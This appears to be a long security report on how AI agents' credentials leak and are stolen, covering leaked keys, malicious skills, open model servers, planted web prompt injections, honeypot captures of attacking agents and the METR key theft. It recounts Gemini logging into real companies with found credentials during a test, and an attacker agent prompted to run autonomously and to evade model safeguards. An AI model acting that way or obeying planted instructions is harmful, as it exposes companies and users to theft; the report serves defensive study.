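Suppose the online shop's developer publishes some of her code on GitHub and forgets that the folder includes her agent's MCP configuration file, which contains the database password. Developers upload their work in batches called commits, and anyone can read a public project's commits, including old ones. Even if she deletes the file the next day, the password stays in the project's history.

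GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts mistakes like this. The company, which sells software for finding exposed secrets, found 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, mainly because people published more code. Public commits rose by 43% to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per 1,000 commits fell slightly, from about 16 to 15. An attacker still gains from the larger total, because searching GitHub takes very little effort per key.

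Some of these secrets would be useless to a thief. GitGuardian recognises some by a format specific to one service, such as a key that always starts with the same characters. It finds others, such as ordinary passwords, from their randomness and the code around them. For types that raise many false alarms, it counts a secret only if the first copy it finds is valid, but it counts other types without that test. It also filters out apparent dummy keys, accepting that this may exclude a few real ones.

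GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files in 2025, of which 2,117, or 8.8%, worked at the time. The number of working secrets is a minimum because GitGuardian cannot test keys for some services. The setup guides for popular MCP servers often show people how to put a key directly in the configuration file, so the shop's developer may only have been following instructions.

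Some OpenClaw users published their agents' whole workspaces, and within days of OpenClaw's surge in popularity in January 2026, GitGuardian had found more than 180 secrets in them. One token gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and a set of credentials gave full access to a financial start-up's server cluster.

Coding agents can also leak secrets in the code they write. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret in 2025, about twice the overall rate. But the monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people. These figures conflict, because the average for the year can't be higher than the worst month, and GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference. From April, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as people's, which could account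 for much of the gap in leak rates.

Credentials also leak outside GitHub. Some companies accidentally leave their own GitLab servers (for code) and Docker registries (for packaged software) open to the internet. GitGuardian found 80,000 credentials on these, of which 10,000 worked. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, which also scans for secrets, found 221,303 working credentials in public datasets on Hugging Face, where people share AI models and training data.

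Searches of public material miss companies' private material, where people seem to be less careful with secrets. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

### Keys that still work after four years

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked. That rate applies only to secrets already confirmed as working, so multiplying it by 28.65 million would not show how many leaked secrets work. The retested group also leans towards long-lived credentials, because a token that lasts an hour would often have expired before anyone could confirm that it worked.

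According to GitGuardian's online summary, 66% of secrets found in 2023 still worked, compared with 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. These are different groups of secrets, but the figures suggest that owners who revoke a leaked key mostly do so early. A key that still works after the first year or so is likely to stay valid for a long time.

GitGuardian emailed 2.5 million automatic warnings to owners of exposed secrets in 2025. When it wrote to 600 organisations about leaked private keys, fewer than 10% replied. The company thinks owners don't replace leaked keys because doing so can break every program that uses them. Finding all the copies is also hard. In data that criminals had collected through poisoned software packages, GitGuardian found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine.

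Some of these keys may belong to abandoned projects and be of no use to a thief. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets give access to little of value. GitGuardian has an interest in making the rest sound dangerous, but thieves have had plenty of time to find a key that has worked for four years.

### Gemini logs in to two real companies

In May 2026, Google's Gemini found working credentials for two companies in public code repositories and used them to enter the companies' systems. Gemini had not been compromised, and no attacker was involved. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models, was giving Gemini hacking exercises against invented companies and had accidentally left the test network connected to the internet.

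Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, also describes a third break-in. The invented target had the same name as a real company, and Gemini guessed passwords until one worked. Google says the model believed the sites were part of the test and stopped in all three cases, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's report. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

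According to a commentary in SC Media, the real problem in two of the cases was that someone had published a working credential and never revoked it. That seems right, since the credentials would have worked for anyone who found them. Gemini searched for them, recognised what they were and logged in without a person directing each step, and an attacker's agent could do the same.

The case doesn't show how often such a search succeeds, because Google and Irregular haven't said in how many tests Gemini found nothing. Nobody has named the three companies, so the account of what happened after each login depends on Google and Irregular. Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

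### Skills that leak

Skills can expose the secrets of both their developers and the people who install them. On many systems, a skill can access whatever the agent can. Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, on February 12, 2026, and randomly sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills.

A keyword search of the sample ruled out 8,343 skills that never mentioned credentials. Automated analysis of the rest left 3,156 that seemed to handle a secret unsafely. The researchers tested each of these in an isolated copy of Claude Code containing fake credentials. They ran each skill three times with an ordinary task and three times with outside content designed to extract the credentials.

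Three reviewers then compared the behavior of the 1,427 skills that had done something suspicious with their descriptions. In most cases, the behavior was legitimate. For example, a weather skill may need to send a key to a weather service. But one skill that offered weather forecasts read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker.

520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. The reviewers judged that 437 of them leaked them by accident and that 83 were malicious. The accidental group had 1,371 separate problems. Some skills appear in more than one row of this table.

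| How the secret gets out | Problems | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed in logs, debugging output or replies | 1,007 | 352 |
| Written into the skill's own files | 249 | 107 |
| Passed in a command line or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Left behind in temporary files or command history | 5 | 5 |

Printed secrets therefore make up 73.5% of the accidental problems, or 59% of all problems, counting the 337 in malicious skills.

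Writing a key into the skill's files is a more direct danger than printing it, because anyone who downloads the skill can read the key. A printed secret normally goes into the agent's context, and an outsider still needs a way to get it from there. Chen and colleagues call nearly 90% of the 520 skills exploitable because they leaked during the tests, which uses the term loosely. In 237 of the 437 accidental cases, the skill leaked in at most one of its three ordinary runs and counted as vulnerable because it leaked at least once under attack.

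After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where a secret was in the skill's own files. But people often copy projects, and more than 50 copies still contained credentials that the original developers had deleted. Revoking the credentials would make those copies harmless, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many owners did so.

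The researchers found signs of AI assistance in the records of 72% of the skills with secrets in their files, and suggest that AI coding tools are spreading the habit of leaving secrets there. The paper doesn't give the share for skills without secrets in their files. People who write skills for agents probably use AI a lot anyway, so 72% may be no higher than the share for skills in general.

### Malicious skills

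The 83 malicious skills are about 0.5% of the sample. At that rate, the whole marketplace would have had around 830, although copies of the same skill make the estimate rough. Chen and colleagues traced one piece of malicious code to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. An earlier study they cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. The two studies used different methods, so the higher rate doesn't show that the problem was growing.

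The number of malicious skills that targeted credentials depends on what is counted. The researchers put only 16 in their credential theft category, which covers methods such as copying keys from environment variables, but they also found 68 skills that sent credentials to addresses an attacker controlled. And 55 of the malicious skills let an outsider run code on the machine, which the outsider could then search for secrets.

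Most of this is ordinary malware packaged as skills. Only 16 of the 520 skills with accidental or malicious leaks worked through written instructions alone. Some may not have been serious attacks. One, called "badguy1", combined a keylogger, a cryptocurrency miner and three other attacks, and its name suggests that somebody made it as a demonstration.

The study probably missed some malicious skills. Each run lasted at most two minutes, so a skill that waited longer before doing anything harmful could have passed. The more detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript. All the skills came from one marketplace. The paper doesn't report how many people installed the malicious ones, so it can't show how many victims there were.

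### Model servers that answer strangers

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default it answers only requests from the same machine, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned for open Ollama servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026), which reported the count in January, puts a little over 30% of them in China.

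Far fewer servers seem to have been open for long. The scans recorded 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 servers, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all sightings. The total may also count some computers more than once, because internet scans usually tell machines apart by their addresses, and a home computer's address can change.

A reply to a scanner's request shows that a stranger could use the server, but it doesn't show that anyone has compromised it. Some of the servers may be decoys that other researchers set up to record attacks.

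An attacker could use an exposed Ollama server for LLMjacking, but stealing secrets through it is harder. Ollama only runs a model, and an agent's tools and credentials may be in a separate program or on another machine. A stranger who sends a prompt to a bare Ollama server gets text back and has no access to the owner's email.

Of the servers, 48% advertised tool support. In Ollama, this label means the model can write a tool request in the right format. The program that sent the prompt has to carry out the request, so any tools a stranger asked for would run on the stranger's own computer, unless the owner had connected something more to the server. SentinelLABS considers the servers more dangerous because of this label, and describes them as able to run code and connect to other systems.

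Some owners of open model servers have probably connected them to collections of documents, since SentinelLABS saw combinations of models that people often use to answer questions from such collections. If the documents were available through the open server, a stranger could ask which API keys they contain. The researchers don't report testing this, and doing so without permission would have meant breaking into other people's systems. So the scan gives a rough count of open model servers, but not of agents that would reveal their secrets to a stranger.

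### Instructions planted on web pages

Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for phrases common in such attacks. They then had Gemini judge whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and checked the results by hand.

Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining how the attack works. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study of the same problem, opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow its examples. A search for text addressed to AI agents could easily flag that note.

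Many of the real planted instructions posed little threat. Some were jokes, such as one that told AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Others were requests to recommend a business or leave the site alone. The malicious ones were meant to delete files or steal data. Some told the AI to collect credentials and email them to the attacker, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Google found few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It saw little use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

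The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases.

Unit 42 and Forcepoint, another security company, published individual cases instead. Unit 42 describes twelve in detail. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten that Forcepoint found in April 2026 by searching for four common phrases. The table groups the cases by what the planted text was meant to make the AI do.

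| Aim of the planted text | Unit 42 | Forcepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pay someone or buy something | 4 | 2 |
| Promote or favour a person, business or website | 3 | 2 |
| Produce nonsense, refuse to answer or change its output | 2 | 3 |
| Delete data or crash a system | 2 | 1 |
| Open a website's administration page | 0 | 1 |
| Reveal a company's contact details | 1 | 0 |
| Send an API key | 0 | 1 |
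| Total | 12 | 10 |

Only one of the 22 asked for a credential, and it may not have been a real attack, because the same text told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Demands for money were more common, though both companies list the same site, which told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. A payment may appeal to attackers because, with a stolen key, they might have to find a buyer.

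Unit 42 says that criminals are now using planted instructions. Its best evidence is a page advertising military glasses, apparently a scam, which contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled a working advert reviewer. The most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output. It doesn't say how many cases its percentages cover, and the three percentages it gives for attackers' aims are consistent with as few as 21 cases.

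Similar text appears on several sites, so Sewani thinks that attackers share organised tools. But people also copy jokes and examples from each other, and one of the ten pages labelled its hidden text "AI funnies".

None of the three searches shows whether an agent followed the planted text. They also covered the places where a capable attacker might be least likely to leave it. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and none of the searches covered private email or support tickets. Searching for stock phrases finds crude attacks most easily. TrendAI's demonstration used a support ticket written like an internal procedure, which might contain none of those phrases. A website could also show the planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve the archive an ordinary page.

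The counts are also getting old. Google's most recent data came from February 2026, and the company expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents became more useful targets.

### Why leaked keys outnumber planted attacks

In public material, GitGuardian found 2,117 working secrets in MCP configuration files alone, while Unit 42 and Forcepoint between them reported one doubtful attempt to steal a key with planted text. Part of the gap arises because leaked keys are easier to find than planted instructions. Many keys have a recognisable format, people who leak them by accident don't hide them, and a scanner can often check with the service whether they work. A well-written planted instruction looks like ordinary text, and its author may have hidden it.

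Even so, the gap is probably real, because it fits what an opportunistic attacker would want. Someone looking for API keys can search public code and often test the keys they find within seconds. An attack that relies on planted text can fail at several more steps, and attackers have little reason to try it while they can get so many keys without it.

That reasoning applies only to published secrets. Unless the shop developer puts her database password on GitHub, an attacker who wants it has to get it from her laptop, her agent or another private copy. If more owners revoked leaked keys or switched to short-lived tokens, public code would yield fewer working secrets, and attacking agents could become more worthwhile.

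## What decoy systems have recorded

Scans can count the keys and model servers that a criminal might find online. To learn whether criminals look for them and what they do next, researchers set up decoys. A decoy system, or honeypot, is a fake vulnerable system that records what visitors send to it. A canary credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when somebody tries to use it. Decoys can be cheap. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, passed for a powerful private AI server.

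### Why attackers' agents reveal themselves

Suppose a criminal runs an agent that breaks into websites. The agent needs a language model, but a provider would charge him for it and might ban his account. So he scans the internet for an open model server and finds a decoy that looks like one. He sends it a greeting, gets a sensible reply and connects his agent to it.

From then on, the decoy receives nearly everything in the agent's context. Model servers usually keep no memory between requests, as Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* explains, so the agent has to resend its instructions, the conversation so far and its list of tools every time. The API key in the sales-report example travelled from the developer's laptop to the model provider in the same way, but here the leak exposes the attacker's plans.

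Zenity Labs caught three operators like this in spring 2026. The first operator's agent sent a 140,000-character prompt and had instructions to attack a French auction site. The second's sent descriptions of 150 hacking tools but no target. The third operator was using OpenAI's Codex, and the requests it sent contained the name of a GitHub account that was probably the operator's.

A decoy records what the attacker wanted and any notes the agent had made about its earlier work. It doesn't record what the agent's tools do afterwards, because those tools run on the attacker's side.

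Some visitors to decoy systems are ordinary users. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a repost of a diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a decoy that somebody had added to a service offering "free" language models. The decoy received a genuine coding session, including its history, file listings and available tools, and only recorded it. A criminal running the same server could have read any secrets in the session and replied with tool requests for the agent to carry out on its user's computer. Anyone who connects an agent to a free model from an unknown source takes that risk.

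### An agent built to run on other people's models

In summer 2026, a decoy run by the security company Symantec received a request containing an attacking agent's complete instructions. The agent's operators had named its autonomous mode "Skynet". According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the request listed about 74 tools, for jobs such as scanning the internet, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling a botnet. The instructions told the model to keep finding and infecting targets for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. They also described credential theft as routine programming to get around the model's safeguards.

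Infosecurity Magazine explains that the hijacked model would have done the planning, while the agent's own modules did the scanning and the break-ins. The model's owner would have paid for its use, so this is LLMjacking. A hijacked model server supplies plans, and the machines in the botnet could all be ordinary infected computers, so TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* is slightly inaccurate when it describes the agent as recruiting other agents into a botnet.

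The capture doesn't show that the agent worked, because Symantec's decoy ran none of the tools. The instructions set a limit of 100,000 steps, but no one observed the agent taking that many. TechRadar notes that Symantec's report gives no number of victims. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, a Russian account based on The Register's, says the researchers have no evidence that the agent has been used in real large-scale attacks.

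Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses before the report came out on October 21. Most visitors were looking for models, trying stolen API keys or probing for configuration files. The day after the Skynet instructions arrived, a visitor asked the model to decode a script that installs cryptocurrency-mining software, apparently on servers that handle video from security cameras.

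Skynet wasn't the first agent of its kind. On June 12, Sysdig, another security company, saw an attacker use an exposed model to run an automated hacking tool. But Symantec's capture included tools for finding more leaked keys and open models, and Symantec thinks the attacker could have used what each theft yielded to carry out the next.

### Stolen keys that pay for more theft

By October, Amazon's decoys were receiving requests from agents that worked this way. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing program that a Chinese developer had released in late July 2026. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In ARTEX, the user sets a goal, a planning agent divides it into tasks, and worker agents carry them out.

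From October 3 to November 5, Amazon's worldwide decoy network, MadPot, captured requests that included the agents' operating memory, according to CJ Moses of Amazon. The most prominent campaign repeated a simple loop:

1. Find an AI application open to the internet, such as a gateway that passes requests to several model providers.
2. Copy the API keys it holds.
3. Test whether the keys work.
4. Add the working keys to a shared pool, which pays for the language model that runs the next search.

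Gateways attract attackers because one gateway can hold a key for every provider it uses. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the operators told their agents to work through countries in a fixed order, put companies ahead of personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. The agents looked for familiar weaknesses, including default administrator passwords and unfinished installations.

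The decoys may well have entered the pool through the same loop. They posed as services for reaching language models, so an agent that mistook one for a working service would have sent Amazon its next planning request, including its memory.

Stolen keys lower the attacker's costs. The hacker who attacked over 1,200 retail sites in 2026 used about $5 worth of tokens on each. An attacker with stolen keys charges the tokens to the keys' owners, although he gives up the money he could have made by selling the keys.

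The loop can sustain itself only if the average key pays for finding at least one more. As an invented example, suppose finding a working key takes $30 of model use. If the attacker can spend $60 on each key before its owner cancels it, each key pays for finding two more and the pool of keys grows. If a spending limit stops him at $15, the pool shrinks and he has to start paying for model use himself. A spending limit on one account therefore helps protect other people's accounts. Amazon says the operators organised the campaign to be self-sustaining, which leaves open whether it covered all its costs.

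Amazon links the campaigns with moderate confidence to several separate groups connected to China. It cites prompts in simplified Chinese, computers set to Chinese time, targets that match Chinese interests, and tools used mainly by such groups. The operators had also ruled out targets in mainland China. Their choice of ARTEX proves little because anyone could download it, and a time zone is easy to fake. But the operators probably didn't expect anyone to read these prompts, so they had little reason to fake the language. The evidence doesn't show whether a government was involved.

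The agents' records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon warns that the attackers didn't necessarily breach all of them. The company couldn't independently verify every outcome in the records, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. That caution is sensible, because language models sometimes generate false reports of success. It's also unclear when the campaign ended. Cybernews writes that Amazon disrupted it on November 5, but Moses gives that date only as the end of the period in which the decoys captured requests.

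The developer of ARTEX took down its public code on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO still circulate, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes one modified version, AntiFox, which attackers used to search compromised web servers for passwords and explore victims' Amazon cloud accounts.

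Estimates of how many machines run ARTEX vary. The security company Censys found 1,465 with control panels open to the internet, the FBI puts the number at more than 1,600, and Arete, which helps companies respond to attacks, tracks about 4,100 addresses that may host it. Some of these could belong to legitimate testers, but ARTEX has had real victims. The FBI's November 13 alert lists several intrusions, all from earlier reports.

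### Ten seconds from theft to use

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security blogger hrbrmstr measured how soon thieves tried credentials stolen from decoys. The decoys posed as developers' computers and handed out canary credentials for Amazon's cloud. On August 29, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and, ten seconds later, began requesting the cheapest language model in Amazon's Nova family. All 19 requests failed because the credentials permitted nothing. On September 3, a machine in Brussels took another credential and tried the same thing ten seconds later.

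The post reports 52 stolen credentials in six days but gives the ten-second delay for only two of the thefts. It doesn't say how many of the 52 anyone tried to use.

Short expiry times do little to stop thieves this fast, because a one-hour token would still have had more than 59 minutes left when they first used it.

The thief's script requested a long list of files, including those where Claude Desktop, the coding assistant Cursor and the coding agent Aider keep their settings. It disguised its requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers, which some site owners let in automatically. So at least one thief is searching web servers for agents' configuration files. The requests don't show how often the thief finds one, since a script can request a missing file with almost no effort.

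A second thief ignored language models and checked whether the stolen keys could send emails and text messages.

It is harder to tell why the first thief wanted a model. He may have been testing the keys before selling them, looking for free computing or checking what else they gave access to. In 2024 the security company Permiso left a key on GitHub and let whoever took it run real models. According to SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, with over 75,000 prompts in two days. Most were sexual roleplay, which suggests that somebody was running a chatbot service on Permiso's account.

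### Canary keys in requests to models

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, looked for theft by companies that carry requests between users and AI models. He put canary credentials and other traceable secrets in nearly 2 million AI requests, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so any later use showed which route had leaked it.

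Attackers used hundreds of the canary keys for Amazon's cloud, some within hours. They checked whether the keys opened stored files and other secrets, and tried to switch on language models. Moore found signs of a compromise at three or more hosting providers. Thieves obtained the contents of some requests that one provider had rejected before they reached a model, so Moore concludes that somebody was copying requests as they arrived.

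An owner can lose an agent's secrets this way even if nobody attacks the agent or the laptop. If the shop's developer had bought access to a model through a cheap reseller, the API key in her agent's debugging output would have passed through the systems of the reseller and of whichever company ran the model.

The average theft rate is low, at hundreds of keys in nearly 2 million requests, but it is a poor guide to any one customer's risk. Moore traced the thefts to particular providers, whose customers might be in serious danger even if other providers' customers lose nothing.

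### Two visitors to decoy MCP servers

One of Amazon's decoys posed as an MCP server with tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. The Czech article *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (Computertrends, 2026) reports that a visitor read the tools' descriptions and took the fake credentials 348 milliseconds later. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It created scheduled tasks to keep itself on the machine, listed the fake storage and user accounts, and tried five ways of getting data out.

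Amazon has moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. It argues that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and that a fixed script couldn't have used them. The argument about scripts is weakened by the fact that MCP servers describe their tools in a standard format, so a fairly simple program could pick out any tool that mentions credentials. Better evidence is that the visitor then changed its approach when a method failed, and that its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it was changing strategy.

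In August 2026, an intruder on another of these decoys tried to set up an attack on other people's agents by adding fake tool descriptions that contained hidden instructions. An agent that connected to the server and read the descriptions would have been told to send credentials to an outside machine, write ransomware or ignore its safety rules, and to hide this from its user.

The public evidence includes few attempts at indirect prompt injection by unauthorized intruders, and this one was incomplete. The intruder never registered the descriptions with the server, no agent loaded them, and he deleted his files when he had finished. Amazon thinks he was testing the method, and his sample ransomware included the key for recovering the data.

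The cloud security company Wiz thinks other attackers have got further. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attempts to make agents run a command that contacts the attacker's server. The attacker can then tell that the agent obeyed, even without seeing its reply. Wiz calls this blind prompt injection. Some sessions ended with cryptocurrency-mining software on the decoy.

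However, Wiz inferred the prompts from the commands that ran afterwards and from published attacks, rather than capturing them. Some of the programs involved, such as the automation tool Node-RED, can run commands without a language model, so an ordinary software flaw might have left the same traces.

Wiz's records show theft from gateways more clearly. Attackers who got into a decoy gateway read its master key from the running program's memory, because the key wasn't in any file. That required detailed knowledge of the gateway software, or a tool written by someone with that knowledge.

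### Nine times as many attempts

On December 3, 2026, Amazon published figures from a year of MadPot's records. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose about ninefold, from about 680,000 in the first quarter to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against everything else that MadPot imitates rose by around 80%, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). So a general increase in attacks can't explain most of the growth in attempts against AI software.

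Part of the increase probably comes from attackers having more flaws to try. Over 70% of the year's AI exploits were new to Amazon, and nearly half targeted flaws published in 2026. The total would also rise if Amazon had added more AI decoys or become better at recognising these attacks. The increase also started from a low level. A total of 6.2 million attempts in a quarter is about 67,000 a day, while MadPot records nearly 2 billion interactions a day, though many of those are presumably much less serious than an attempted break-in.

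The median delay before a new decoy recorded activity also fell, from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the shortest delay was 87 seconds. Sources differ on which activity the median refers to. Computertrends describes it as the time to first contact, which might be a harmless scan, while Infobae and Clubic (2026) describe it as the time to the first attack on AI software.

On either reading, the owner of a new AI server has little time to secure it after connecting it to the internet. In 2024, an owner who waited until the next morning to set a password would have had a fair chance of doing so before an attack. Clubic points out that Amazon sells security services for AI systems, but Amazon's advice to secure the server before connecting it would be right even if the true delay before an attack were several times longer.

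### Who visits a decoy

The published totals count different things.

| Decoys | Period | What the total counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Attack sessions | 91,000 |
| Symantec | Until October 21, 2026 | Outside requests of any kind | 127,000 |
| Amazon | Third quarter of 2026 | Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software | 6.2 million |
| hrbrmstr | August 29 to September 3, 2026 | Canary credentials taken | 52 |

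None of these figures shows how many attackers there were. In the GreyNoise data, just two addresses probed AI services tens of thousands of times, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Counting addresses can also mislead, because one person can use many. hrbrmstr couldn't tell whether the six cloud machines in his study belonged to one thief or to several who shared a script.

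GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, suspected that some of the sessions it recorded came from grey-hat researchers, who probe other people's systems without permission but may not intend to steal anything.

Decoys mostly attract opportunistic attackers, who try any server that responds. A spy who wants one ministry's files has no reason to visit a fake model server at an unrelated address, and a careful criminal may recognise a decoy and leave. The operators whose plans reached Zenity Labs, Symantec and Amazon had all trusted a server they knew nothing about, so they may have been less careful than most.

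*Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* suggests a more private decoy, a fake server listed in an agent's own configuration file, where only someone already on the machine is likely to find it. Such a decoy could catch a targeted attacker, but one company's records would be little help in estimating how common these attacks are.

Even an accurate count of attackers wouldn't show how many victims there were. The shop's real gateway might have a strong password, or no connection to the internet. A decoy's owner also decides in advance which attacks will appear to work, so the decoy's records can't show how often attacks succeed against real systems.

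Amazon came closer to measuring how often attacks succeed when it found an attacker's own server open to the internet. The server's records covered about 48 hours of attacks on East Asian universities in September 2026 by AI agents called Cairn, according to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*. The agents took 11 minutes to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program, which gave the attackers a way into a university's network. The agents failed to gain control of a database after about 16 hours and 148 actions, and failed to get into another server after trying more than 30,000 username and password combinations.

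## Reported thefts and intrusions

Decoys record what attackers try to do, while evidence of thefts from real people comes from victims and the companies that investigate break-ins. Their reports can describe a single theft in detail but are a poor guide to how common such thefts are, because victims may not notice a theft or may choose not to make it public.

### An agent that gave away its key

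In March 2026, an attacker asked an AI agent for its API key and got it. The agent belonged to a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR (2026) describes this theft and a later attack on its systems.

The researcher was running agents on a personal machine in Amazon's cloud and managed them through a web page on the public internet, behind a Google login. The page was "vibe-coded", which usually means an AI model wrote the code and a person checked little of it. A flaw made the page fail open, so when the login check broke, it let everyone in and gave no warning. For several days, anyone who found the page could talk to the agents.

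METR suspects that the attacker found the site in a public list of new websites. Websites need certificates for encrypted connections, and the issuers record these certificates in public logs. An attacker can search the logs for site names containing terms related to agents or language models, then check each new site for keys.

The attacker took the API key. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to a machine remotely, so repairing the web page would not have kept the attacker out. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits on models available to any paying customer.

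The attacker got in by direct access, without malware or planted text. METR lost no money, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. The damage was also limited because the researcher had no access to confidential models or data, and the stolen key worked only for public models.

If METR is right about how the attacker found the page, this was an opportunistic attack that happened to yield an unusually valuable key. In the hypothetical mass attack, 100 stolen secrets sold for $20 each, bringing in $2,000. A thief who resold METR's credits at 1% of their value would have made $6,000 from one key. An opportunistic attacker may therefore earn most of their income from a few exceptional keys, without needing to know in advance who owns them.

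### Why nobody noticed for three weeks

METR often runs experiments that use huge numbers of tokens, so heavy use didn't look strange. A provider rejects requests when a customer sends too many at once, so repeated rejections can mean that somebody else is using the account. But METR's staff were used to such errors, because they test many models before release, when the errors often appear for no good reason. Also, not everyone could see the data on rejected requests in METR's internal dashboard.

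Owners of stolen keys often discover the theft from the bill, but METR had free credits and so received no bill. It also could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

A bill might not have helped much, because a customer who checks the account once a month would discover the abuse too late. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled several LLMjacking cases in 2026. In some of them, charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and the worst reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). METR's attacker averaged less than $30,000 of usage a day.

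### A near miss at METR

In early May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. Unlike the March thief, these attackers had chosen METR specifically. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced models. They used agents heavily to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems, tried to log in with stolen passwords, scanned new services as METR put them online, and sent phishing messages to staff.

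METR runs a public website where people can read transcripts of its model tests. The site let visitors query a database, and a bug in that feature gave access to unpublished results. The database should have contained only data from public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive model output.

The attackers tried this feature in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private. To read private material, they would have had to find and exploit the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing a single error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. An independent security researcher later reported the bug and received a bounty.

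METR was also a little lucky that the attackers didn't try again. After the warning, it took down nearly all its public services, including this one, but a few days later it put the feature back online without having noticed the bug.

### An infostealer collects an agent's files

In February 2026, Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken the OpenClaw files of one infected user. The haul included three things that could help a thief:

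- a gateway token, which lets its holder give the agent orders from another machine, but only if the owner has left OpenClaw's interface open to the internet
- the private key of the user's device, which a thief could use to sign messages as that device
- the agent's memory files, along with a file called soul.md that describes how the agent should behave.

According to Hudson Rock, the memory files probably contained private messages, calendar entries and daily logs. It doesn't report that the thief used any of this. An infostealer operation can collect tens of thousands of logs of stolen data, so the thief may never have opened these files.

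The malware had no component designed for OpenClaw. It searched the disk for file types and folder names that often contain secrets, and copied what it found. This suggests the theft was opportunistic, because someone targeting this person's agent would have known which folder to take. Hudson Rock does give OpenClaw's folder as an example of the names the malware looked for, so the malware's developers may have added OpenClaw to a longer list. The attack would still be opportunistic, since the malware presumably checks the same list on every computer it infects.

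Hudson Rock expects infostealer developers to add dedicated components for OpenClaw, as they have for Chrome and Telegram. These would make agents' files easier to sort and sell, though the thief in this case collected them without one.

### Poisoned packages and stolen build tokens

Programmers build much of their software from packages that other people publish. They download JavaScript packages from a public library called npm and Python packages from one called PyPI. An attacker who gets malicious code into a popular package can reach everyone who installs it.

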